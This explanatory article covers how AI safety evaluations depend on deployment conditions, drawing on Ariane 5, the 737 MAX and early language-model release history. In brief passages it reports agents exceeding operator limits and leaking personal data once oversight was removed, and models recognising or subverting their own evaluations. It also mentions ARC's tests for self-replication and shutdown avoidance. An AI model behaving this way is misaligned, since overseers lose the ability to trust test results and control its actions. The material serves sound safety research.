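# AI safety evaluations and oversight when deployment conditions change

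## What a safety evaluation assumes about deployment

A safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or tends to do, to help people judge the risk of using it. One evaluation might ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, several hundred questions about dangerous chemicals and count the answers that would help a poisoner. Another might give the model a computer and a task and record whether it deletes files it wasn't asked to touch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments, uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, before or after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a statistical paper from the research arm of a security vendor, says that every major AI laboratory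 now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to base decisions on them.

Deployment is the step from the laboratory into real use. Oversight means the people, rules and automated monitors that watch a model in use and can stop it. A safeguard is a measure outside the model's own capabilities that prevents or limits harm. Examples include a spending limit and a classifier, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as dangerous so that the developer can block or log them. People therefore rarely use a model on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the word "system" for one or more models together with other parts, such as a chat interface.

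A deployment condition is a fact about how people use a model that an evaluation's conclusion depends on. A full conclusion states that the model stays below a given level of risk with particular tools, users, safeguards and supervision, on tasks of a particular length. People usually shorten this to "the model is safe", which omits the conditions and the level of risk. Kaur makes this point about harm rates, which depend on the model but also on how testers try to draw out the harm, how they score the answers, what threat they have in mind and how they pick the trials. A change in any of these changes the measured rate, even when the model stays the same.

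Safety results depend on context even when the model is tested on its own, with no product around it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety changes with the answer format and with the scaffold, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. Developers may also have tuned the model to the direct test setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes this limit in its definition of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context".

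### Six kinds of condition

An appendix to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists variables that affect the risk of a deployment, including the number of users, the length of the chains of action a model may take, the depth of access and how closely the model is monitored. The list was meant to give a developer with a worrying test result something to tighten. Since somebody could later loosen the same limits, the list also shows what a safety evaluation assumes about deployment. These conditions fall into six kinds: access, tools and network, duration, supervision, safeguards, and version.

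When a bank tests a chatbot on forty of its own employees and then puts it on its public website, access to the model changes. Access covers who can use a model, how many people can use it, and how much they can do with it. Some developers let customers train a model further, while others only let them type questions. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, is at the restricted end of this range. Google's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), states that small or private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticizes most evaluations for leaving out the user. They test isolated prompts and responses, though the safety of an answer depends on who is asking and why.

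Tools and network connections determine what a model's output can do. If an assistant only drafts emails, its user reads each one before sending it, but an assistant with access to the mail account can send an email before the user sees it. A model that takes actions through tools over many steps, instead of only answering, is called an agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded no violations when models could only chat, but did record them in stress tests that gave agents the authority to act. The tests were designed to provoke failure, so the rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. The absence of violations in chat is the more useful finding, because a company could watch a chatbot behave well for a year and learn very little about the agent it plans to build from it.

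Duration is how long a model works before anyone checks its work. An agent takes a few steps to correct one formula in a spreadsheet, but may take hundreds to reconcile a firm's invoices overnight, and an early mistake there can affect every later step. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that a typical trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, can involve hundreds of tool calls.

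If a shop clerk approves all of an assistant's refunds in advance and goes home, instead of reviewing each one as it is proposed, nobody is there to catch the assistant's errors. The assistant may also make more errors. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took scenarios in which agents had acted safely and changed one feature at a time. Removing oversight turned 45 of 86 safe cases (52.3%) unsafe, while changing the scale of what was at stake turned 14 of 78 (17.9%) unsafe. In one case, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent the same data once the user had authorised sharing beforehand and become unavailable. The samples are small and the scenarios artificial, but the results suggest that supervision affects how often an agent fails as well as how many of its failures somebody stops.

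Safeguards differ between products built on one model. A school gives pupils a homework helper with a filter that blocks violent material, while a tutoring firm uses the same model without the filter. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that evaluators sometimes relax safeguards to observe behaviour that the safeguards would suppress, so a reader of the result has to know whether the safeguards were on. A safeguard's effectiveness can also change after release as the pool of adversaries grows, according to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

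The last kind concerns the system's version. A travel agency might test a booking assistant in March, only for the supplier to replace the underlying model in April. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that the organisation vouching for the product may not control such updates, which undermines the idea of freezing an approved configuration. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) goes further, arguing that without controlled changes and repeated tests, evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next, however small the difference. The reviewers cite the security firm CrowdStrike, whose update to a previously validated product caused catastrophic harm.

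### Three ways a condition fails

Suppose a hospital's evaluation of a note-writing assistant is based on the assumption that nurses read every summary, but the nurses have too many patients and have never read more than a few. No later event will reveal that the assumption was false from the start; somebody has to go to the ward and look. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can similarly depend on the assumption that their questions resemble what users ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which may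 not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

A deployment condition that an evaluation assumes often does hold until someone decides to change it, as when a manager raises a spending limit or a supplier ships an update. That person may not know that a safety conclusion depends on the old condition, and sometimes the condition changes with hardly any decision at all. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey on robots, describes a hypothetical fleet in a building whose contractor has promised a certain lift interface, floor finish and wireless coverage. Over two quarters, other people add devices that crowd the wireless network, the cleaners switch to another product, and a firmware update to the lift alters a timeout. A duty to give notice would have caught only the firmware update. Somebody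 has to measure the floor and the wireless signal to detect the other changes.

The model or an outsider can also break a condition that the evaluation assumed. For example, an attacker may get past a filter, or an agent may exceed the limits its operators set. Because no one in the company chose the change, a procedure for approving changes won't catch it, and the developer has to rely on monitoring and on finding weak points before others do. For this reason, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer that keeps a red team, a group that searches for weaknesses, working after release. The model may even compromise the test itself. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case noted that, without independent checks of the test apparatus, nobody can rule out that the model has subverted the evaluation.

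### How the failure rate depends on the mix of uses

People use one model for many things, and it fails at some of them more often than at others. Let c stand for a context of use, w_c for the share of all use that falls in that context, and r_c for the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is the weighted average

r = Σ w_c r_c

where the shares add up to 1. The rate r can rise because the model gets worse in some context. It can also rise because use moves towards contexts where the model was always poor, and in that case nobody has touched the model.

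Yang and colleagues give an example of a robot that handles four kinds of situation, with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94%. At release, these situations make up 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% of its work; later, they make up 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The robot's overall success rate therefore drops from 96.2% to 94.25%, below a service standard of 95%, even though its control software and hardware haven't changed.

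Shifts in deployment traffic are normal. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the causes, and say that a forecast of misbehaviour is conditional on the traffic used to make it. In their ChatGPT data, median misbehaviour rates varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during that period make the comparison less clear.

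Take now an invented example. A company has an office agent that does something harmful on 0.01% of short tasks and on 2% of long ones. At launch 1% of its tasks are long, so

r = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

Before launch the company tests the agent on 3,000 runs with this mix of tasks. The chance that no run fails is (1 − 0.0003) multiplied by itself 3,000 times, about 41%. An agent that fails one long task in fifty thus has a fair chance of a perfect score. Suppose that it gets one. Users come to trust the agent and hand it bigger jobs, until 30% of tasks are long:

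r = 0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0061, or about 0.61%.

The rate is now about twenty times what it was. As the business has grown, the agent has also gone from 10,000 runs a month at launch to 1,000,000. At launch, people reviewed every run and caught 90% of the failures. Now they review a random tenth of the runs and still catch 90% of the failures in the runs they review.

| Invented example | At launch | Later |
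|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of long tasks | 1% | 30% |
| Overall failure rate | about 0.03% | about 0.61% |
| Failures a month | about 3 | about 6,070 |
| Share of runs under review | 100% | 10% |
| Share of all failures that reviewers catch | 90% | 9% |
| Uncaught failures a month | about 0.3 | about 5,500 |

Uncaught failures rise from roughly one every three months to thousands a month, even though the model is the same. Higher volume multiplies them by 100, longer tasks by about 20, and reduced review by about 9, because the share of failures that go uncaught rises from 10% to 91%.

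*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. A failure too rare to appear in any test can therefore still appear in use. The paper proposes scoring how close each test query comes to producing a failure, tracking how the highest scores grow as the sample grows, and extrapolating to deployment volume. This helps when deployment inputs resemble the test inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) cautions that the forecast may be wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

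### What the 3,000 clean runs established

The company could fairly have concluded from its test that, with the launch mix of tasks, fewer than one run in a thousand fails. If n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs the limit is 0.1%, and the true rate at launch, 0.03%, was below it.

The company learned almost nothing about long tasks. Only about 30 of the 3,000 runs were long, and an agent that fails on 2% of long tasks would complete 30 of them without a failure 55% of the time. Taken alone, those 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate on long tasks as high as 9.5%, at the same 95% confidence. If 30% of its tasks were long, an agent with that failure rate would fail on nearly 3% of all its runs, so the test did not rule out a considerably worse result than the one that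 occurred. The test also provided no evidence about the reviewers, because it measured the agent.

Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on samples from the test distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test distribution to deployment. All the harm could come from inputs that the test rarely samples but users send all the time.

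If the company had used half of its 3,000 runs on long tasks, it would have expected about 30 failures and would almost certainly have seen at least one. It would also have had a separate failure rate for each kind of task, and could have updated the formula each month with the current share of each kind. However, according to *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), validity belongs to a particular use of a configured test's results, so combining those results with new deployment base rates is a new use that needs its own evidence. For the office agent, that evidence would have to show that the failure rate on long tasks stayed at 2% as review decreased. The oversight results in *AURA-Eval* are a reason to doubt that it did, and if the rate rose, the estimate of 5,500 uncaught failures a month is too low.

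The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. But test designers often write a few hundred templates and vary each one, and variants of the same template tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but it is certain that this correlation reduces the information the runs provide.

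A failure rate counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. Similarly, a company that moves its agent from drafting memos to paying suppliers can face a larger risk even if the failure rate stays the same.

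Supervision during a test makes failures harder to count. Yang and colleagues consider 500 robot runs in which nothing bad happened, but a person or a backup controller stepped in during 12 of them. Nobody knows how those 12 runs would have ended without the intervention, so the failure rate without supervision could be anywhere from 0 to 2.4% in this sample. A reported rate of zero would describe the robot together with its supervisors, and would no longer apply once they were gone.

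## How engineers learned to track assumptions, 1993–2019

Long before anyone evaluated a language model, engineers had to deal with conditions that stopped holding. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The fault was in a unit that had worked on Ariane 4 and that the rocket's builders had reused almost unchanged.

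### Ariane 5 and the flight path of Ariane 4

An inertial reference system measures which way a rocket points and how it moves. Ariane 5 had two, one active and one on standby, running the same software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), that software calculated a "horizontal bias", a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number. It then converted the result to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit.

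The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The unit's designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which a healthy backup can cover, but a design error affects both units. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

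Programmers could have added code to handle the overflow. They had gone through every operation that might cause an error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload to 80%, reasoning that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but there was so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers.

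The calculation had no use after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers let it run into the flight so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, and the Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers used software models instead of the real units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board thought the specification should have declared the restrictions on the unit's use. Comparing those restrictions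 with the new trajectory would have revealed the conflict.

### The pilots in the 737 MAX assessment

The assumption that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX was about the people supervising the machine. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which tended to push the aeroplane's nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, when just one sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aeroplanes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

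Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It classified this hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating depended on a timely response from the pilots. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow memorised procedures. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

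Pilots tried out the hazard in a simulator, but Boeing's engineers reproduced only the stabilizer movement, without the sensor fault that would cause it. In real flight, the same fault also shook the control column as a stall warning and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Nobody had tested whether a crew would pick the right procedure with all of this happening at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each movement until the last few.

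Boeing also expanded MCAS during development, extending it to lower speeds in March 2016, after engineers had made the preliminary hazard assessments. The change prompted them to repeat the assessments with pilots in a motion simulator, and they kept the hazard classification, but these tests still left out the other alerts. A reassessment trigger, an event that obliges a developer to evaluate again, achieves little if the new evaluation contains the old assumption.

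The NTSB wrote its report while the foreign investigations were still open, and relied on preliminary accident reports. Its evidence includes the aeroplane's flight just before the Lion Air crash, when different pilots met the same fault, switched off the powered stabilizer control after several nose-down movements, and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about the alerts, but the aeroplane flew again with the fault still there. The crew's recovery gave Boeing's assumption some support, but they had responded more slowly than Boeing expected, which was a warning that the assumption was weak.

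After the first crash, the FAA ordered a fuller description of the fault in the flight manual and told pilots to leave the power to the stabilizer off. These instructions were better, but they still relied on a crew carrying them out under stress. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the aeroplane remained out of balance, and the data suggest that the power was on again shortly before the final dive.

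### Assumption-Based Planning

Military planning already had a method for tracking assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder et al., 1993) describes how RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army. Army planners used to project the most likely future from current trends and plan for that. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single future seemed very likely, so RAND started from a plan's assumptions and asked what could make them false.

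An assumption, in their definition, is an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. They deliberately ignored how certain it seems, since people will defend a judgment as a fact. The method has five steps, which one can apply in hindsight to Ariane 5:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. One is that the horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit range for as long as the calculation runs. Another is that a fault in one inertial unit leaves the other healthy.
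2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the planning period. The new flight path breaks the assumption about the range, and since both units run the same code, the assumption about the backup goes with it.
3. Set signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability. Engineers could have calculated the highest expected bias for every planned flight path and raised an alarm at, say, half the limit. Measurements from Ariane 4 flights would have been no use, because they would have looked normal until the day Ariane 5 flew.
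4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true (or, if its failure would be welcome, to bring that about). Protecting the conversion is one. Another is to switch the calculation off at lift-off, as the Inquiry Board recommended, so that the bias has no time to grow.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for the failure of the assumption in spite of everything. The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. A unit built that way might have kept the rocket under control after the overflow.

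Dewar and colleagues add a rule for deciding which actions cannot wait. An organisation can delay an action if a signpost will give enough warning or, without warning, if the action is quick enough to help after the failure. On Ariane 5, the overflow in flight left a fraction of a second to respond, so the engineers would have had to act before launch.

The Ariane engineers did part of this unprompted. Their list of seven variables was a good start on step 1, but they did not compare it with the new trajectory. The fatal assumption was also harder to spot beforehand than it is in hindsight, because reviews in a programme of that size deal with thousands of problems and potential failures, as the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out.

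RAND's work for the Army shows one way to look for assumptions without hindsight. The researchers read the documents behind a draft doctrine, talked to the people who wrote them, and found 23 assumptions, eight of which nobody had written down. To find events that could make these assumptions false, they asked 16 specialists to imagine waking after sleeping for 30 years. Each specialist could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world to work out what the Army was now for. People ask about what they suspect may have changed, so the questions produced a list of possible changes without anyone having to predict one.

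Signposts, the events that would show an assumption was failing, were harder to identify. One assumption was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining stability around the world, and the United Nations might take over that role. The workshop found no single event that would show this had happened. One UN intervention would not be enough, and neither would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. Dewar and colleagues also admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. They tested whether planners found it useful, which is weak evidence that it prevents failures.

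### Warning signs from a hazard analysis

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted RAND's ideas to engineering. She believes that most major accidents follow a gradual drift into danger as people relax controls under financial or time pressure. If so, the drift can be detected. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. When someone chooses such a measurement in advance, the report's term for it is an assumption indicator.

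Her method for finding assumptions starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller may fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. They work out how each could happen and design measures against it. Those measures also depend on assumptions, such as that pilots will follow a procedure, and analysts add these to the list.

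Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 within five nautical miles. They assumed traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so someone has to track traffic density and have the calculations redone if it rises too far. For each indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption proves wrong.

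Designers can foresee some changes, and for these they can set a signpost and prepare a response, much as makers of AI medical devices now agree some changes with regulators in advance. For unplanned changes, the people running the system need to keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, which Leveson calls assumption checking. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany despite TCAS, the onboard system meant to prevent collisions. The safety design assumed that two ground controllers would be on duty, but the control centre had not kept to this at night for some time. It also assumed that airlines trained pilots to obey TCAS when it contradicted the ground controller, but the airline involved had long not done so. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking the training or the person responsible wasn't doing it.

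Someone also has to correct a problem once it is found. In 1984, a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a deadly gas. An audit two years earlier had listed most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether each could fail during the system's lifetime, not by estimating how likely it is to fail. She distrusts such estimates because they can be badly wrong. Boeing had assumed one battery failure in 10 million flight hours on its 787, but there were two in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Leveson's test can produce a very long list, and tracking many things may still not reveal a coming accident. NASA was collecting 600 measurements every month before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, and none helped to predict the loss. Dewar and colleagues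 would shorten an unmanageable list by ranking assumptions by importance multiplied by probability, which requires the estimates that Leveson distrusts. She ranks them by the severity of the hazard instead. Her approach is better for rare disasters, although it gives little help in choosing between two assumptions whose failure would be equally bad.

### Operating limits for automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles write many of the expected conditions into the design as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle's automation is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Suppose an airport shuttle's domain is two marked lanes, dry weather and speeds up to 30 km/h. When it starts to snow, the shuttle is outside its domain, and its good record in dry weather is only weak evidence that it will drive safely.

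A human driver would notice snow and slow down or stop. As Koopman and Widen (2024) observe, a vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own operating limits, in an open world that its designers do not control. Recognising those limits is therefore one of the vehicle's safety functions, and engineers must test it as they test the brakes.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and prescribes the topics the case must address. UL, which publishes the standard, says it sets no pass or fail criteria. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds. Each indicator is attached to a particular claim in the safety case, so crossing the threshold calls that claim into question.

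The shuttle's safety case might claim that the shuttle meets snow no more than once in 10,000 km, because dispatchers check the forecast. The metric is the number of encounters with snow per 10,000 km, and the threshold is one. If the shuttle meets snow three times in that distance, the claim is false, and engineers can see this before there is a crash or anyone is hurt. They then have to find out whether the forecasts or the dispatchers are at fault, and correct the operation or the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes this use of metrics to link a safety case to information from actual operation. Researchers have since applied the idea to frontier AI.

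### Why general-purpose models are harder

Ariane 5's engineers had its predicted flight path before launch, and a single comparison of that path with the software's limits would have exposed the fault. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no such prediction, because it cannot list everything that users will try. The same model may draft a will and rewrite a hospital's database on the same day. There is also no agreed scale for measuring how far a new request is from those in the test.

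Even for road vehicles, UL 4600's lists of things to consider are non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add to them, according to the standard's scope as reproduced by GlobalSpec. Koopman (2024) asks what happens to a safety case if nobody can fully know the environment. Still, a vehicle's designers know that it will be on a road, and they can measure its speed and the rain.

A developer can make the problem smaller by limiting what the product does. An assistant that only changes bookings for one airline has something close to an operational design domain, and the airline can count the requests that fall outside it. The developer of an open-ended assistant can still list the tools it may use, its spending limit, its version and the share of its work that people review. Signposts work for these conditions but work badly for uses that nobody has thought of, so the developer has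 to rely more on hedging. A spending limit or a way to stop the model can reduce the damage whichever use goes wrong.

The 737 MAX is a closer comparison than the rocket in this respect. Boeing could have put crews in a simulator with all the alerts that a false sensor reading sets off and timed their responses, even though it could not have listed everything a frightened crew might do.

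## Limited access and safety margins for language models, 2019–2024

The first companies to build large language models could not anticipate everything people would do with them, so they limited who could use them. This was their main safeguard for a few years, but it weakened as models spread further than their developers intended. People also kept finding ways to make finished models more capable after testing, which limiting access did not address. To allow for these improvements, some developers began to leave a safety margin between the capability they measured and the level they considered dangerous.

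### Access as a safeguard, 2019–2023

In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. Because the company worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released one intermediate size in May, another in August and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

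A staged release of this kind gains time only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. In August 2019 two computer science graduates released their own model of the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. When OpenAI published its largest version less than three months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The graduates' release therefore seems to have done little harm, although GPT-2 was probably too weak for this to be much evidence about later models. Developers still release models in stages, but they now tend to start with selected users instead of smaller models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

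When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights (the trained model's parameters) on its own servers. Customers sent text through an interface and received the model's continuation. They had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch. OpenAI could also monitor how customers used the model and cut off their access, which it could not do with a published copy of GPT-2.

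The review relied on people using a product as its maker had described it. Players of AI Dungeon, an early text adventure game, could type whatever they liked, so reviewing the game in advance could not determine what they would type. In 2021 OpenAI's monitoring revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children, and OpenAI told the company behind the game to act. OpenAI found out because the model was still running on its own servers.

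OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Developers have since largely replaced product-by-product review with automated checks on all users, with exceptions for those they trust. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers that guard the model, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

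In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied. The licence forbade commercial use, and Meta relied on every recipient to keep the files private. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to take down copies, but it could not withdraw the model. In March researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600, showing how cheaply anyone with the weights could improve them.

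Meta let anyone download Llama 2, the successor to Llama, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Companies that keep their models' weights private now treat theft of the weights as a distinct danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies and found measures to protect the weights in eleven.

### The outside tests of GPT-4

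Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC found the model ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI's system card, a safety report that accompanies a model, disclosed the limits of this finding. ARC had tested several early versions but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on a chosen kind of task. The released version could take in longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions.

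ARC's result therefore applied to some early versions of GPT-4, with the prompts and tools that ARC's staff gave them. Nine days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code. By the end of the month, an independent developer had published AutoGPT, a program that made GPT-4 set itself tasks and work through them in a loop. Nobody reported that these tools enabled GPT-4 to survive on its own, so ARC's conclusion appears to have been right, but the evidence for it came from weaker systems than the ones people were using a month after the release.

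Later policies call for more thorough attempts to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review the Risk Reports it began requiring of itself in 2026. Giving testers access to the exact version that users will get remains a separate problem, because developers often keep training a model during testing.

### How much a later addition is worth

Plugins and AutoGPT are post-training enhancements, which make a model more capable after it has been trained. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on how much five kinds of enhancement improve models: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

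These results come from different benchmarks, and ten more points in mathematics may be worth more or less than ten more points in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the extra training that would have produced it. Suppose that a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C. With the enhancement, the model reaches a score p* on some benchmark. Let C′ be the computation needed to train a model that reaches p* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is then

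CEG = C′ / C

If the enhanced model scores as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. Strictly, this assumes that the developer trained both models as efficiently as possible, so that C and C′ are the minimum computation needed.

One example from Davidson and colleagues uses school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge solutions, picked the one it rated highest. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had no judge. The researchers estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much computation to train, so adding a judge improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the original training computation, but each problem then took about 200 times as much computation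 as before.

| Enhancement | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | A calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | A web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
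| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS | A scaffold that turns a model into an agent | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Verification | A judge that picks among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data cleaning | Further training on well-prepared scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

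Most of the enhancements in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost roughly $50 million, those percentages come to $500,000 and $5,000. These sums exclude people's time, which can be considerable, but many groups that could never train such a model could afford them.

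These figures are all rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had a reason to pick benchmarks that made their methods look good. A gain can also be large because more training hardly helps on a particular benchmark, which makes the enhancement look better by comparison. For one combination of techniques, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their extrapolated values look implausible.

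A gain of 20 does not make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, because an enhancement may help with only some tasks. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. Combining two enhancements probably gives less than the product of their gains. The review does support the weaker claim that cheap additions can improve a model in particular areas as much as ten or a hundred times the training would.

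A capability measured in safety testing is a lower limit on what people may later get out of the same model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best enhancements available at the time and that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of concern. They add that a developer could use a smaller safety margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can stop a risky enhancement. OpenAI could have done this with GPT-3, but Meta could not do it with LLaMA once the model's weights were public.

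### Margins and test intervals in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first policy of its kind from a major developer, set numerical values for both the safety margin and the interval between tests. Anthropic promised to hold back a model, or pause its training, if the model's capabilities required safeguards that weren't ready. These capabilities were substantial help with catastrophic misuse and early signs that a model could replicate on its own.

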